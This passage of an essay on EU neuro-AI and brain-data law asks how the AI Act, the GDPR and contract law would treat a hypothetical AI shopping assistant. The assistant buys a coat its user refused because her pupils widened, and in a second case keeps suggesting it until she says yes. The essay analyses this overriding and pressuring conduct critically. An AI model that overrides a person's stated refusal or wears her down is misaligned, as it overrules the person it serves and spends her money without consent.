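*Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (ERA Portal Austria, 2026) summarises an expert group's advice. The group wants EU law to define and strengthen protection for brain data and for inferences drawn from them. It also wants to protect people from "disproportionate control" when others use those inferences in important decisions. It further recommends responsible development of large AI models trained on brain data, stronger public oversight, and a review of whether existing EU laws are adequate.

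Protecting inferences would fill a gap, since a company can delete a recording and keep what it inferred from it. But if lawmakers define brain data narrowly, the new protection wouldn't cover an inference from the diner's pupils. The recommendation on disproportionate control comes closest to addressing whether a reading should override what a person says. It would limit the reading's influence but wouldn't make the person's own statement decisive.

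According to Eurasia Review's *Could Your Brain Data Be Used Against You?*, an October 2026 report by the UN Secretary-General warns against treating brain signals as "direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness". This is a good principle for judges and police officers weighing evidence, but it doesn't address what someone may do with a signal that turns out to be reliable.

### A shopping assistant that ignores "no"

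Suppose the diner lives in the EU and her assistant also shops for her. It shows her a €300 coat and she says no, but her pupils widen, so it buys the coat.

The ban on inferring emotions doesn't apply, because she isn't at work or in education. The company can satisfy the duty to inform her by mentioning the pupil readings when she sets up the glasses. From December 2027, it may also have to ensure that a human overseer can disregard or reverse the system's output. But the company chooses the overseer, and the Act doesn't give her the same power.

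The ban on manipulation also fits this case poorly, because it concerns systems that distort people's decisions, and this assistant ignored her decision without distorting it.

The GDPR is more promising. If she agreed to pupil readings for "recommendations", using them to buy something probably goes beyond that consent. If the terms mentioned purchases, the company would still have to show that her consent was specific and informed. Either way, the dispute would be about whether the company used her data lawfully. In Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025), Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation similarly says that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect neural data, not to regulate the algorithms that use the data.

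Her best protection comes from much older law. A contract needs agreement, and she refused. Under EU consumer law, she doesn't have to pay for goods she never ordered, and her silence after they arrive doesn't count as acceptance. A US federal court applied a similar principle in 2016, when it found Amazon liable for charging parents for in-app purchases their children made without the parents' consent.

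A general permission to buy things for her hardly covers a coat she has just turned down, even if the company argues that she gave that permission when she accepted the terms. If the terms said that the assistant could follow her pupil responses over her stated choice, a court could refuse to enforce that term under EU rules on unfair contract terms.

Contract law protects a shopper who says no to a company's coat because it treats her "no" as a refusal. Even if the company proved that she longed for the coat, it wouldn't have shown that she bought it. Data protection law more often treats what she says as a report about herself, which can be inaccurate, so better evidence can count against her.

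Now suppose the assistant accepts her "no" but suggests the coat again whenever her pupils widen, until she says yes. She has agreed to buy it, so contract law gives her much less help. EU consumer law bans persistent and unwanted sales messages, and that ban might cover this. She can also object to the use of her data for direct marketing, including any profiling for that purpose. The company must then stop, even if it argues that her pupils show she enjoys the suggestions.

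This is the closest the GDPR comes to making what she says binding on the company. But the company might deny that an assistant's suggestions are direct marketing, and it could still show her the coat in an advertisement that everyone sees.
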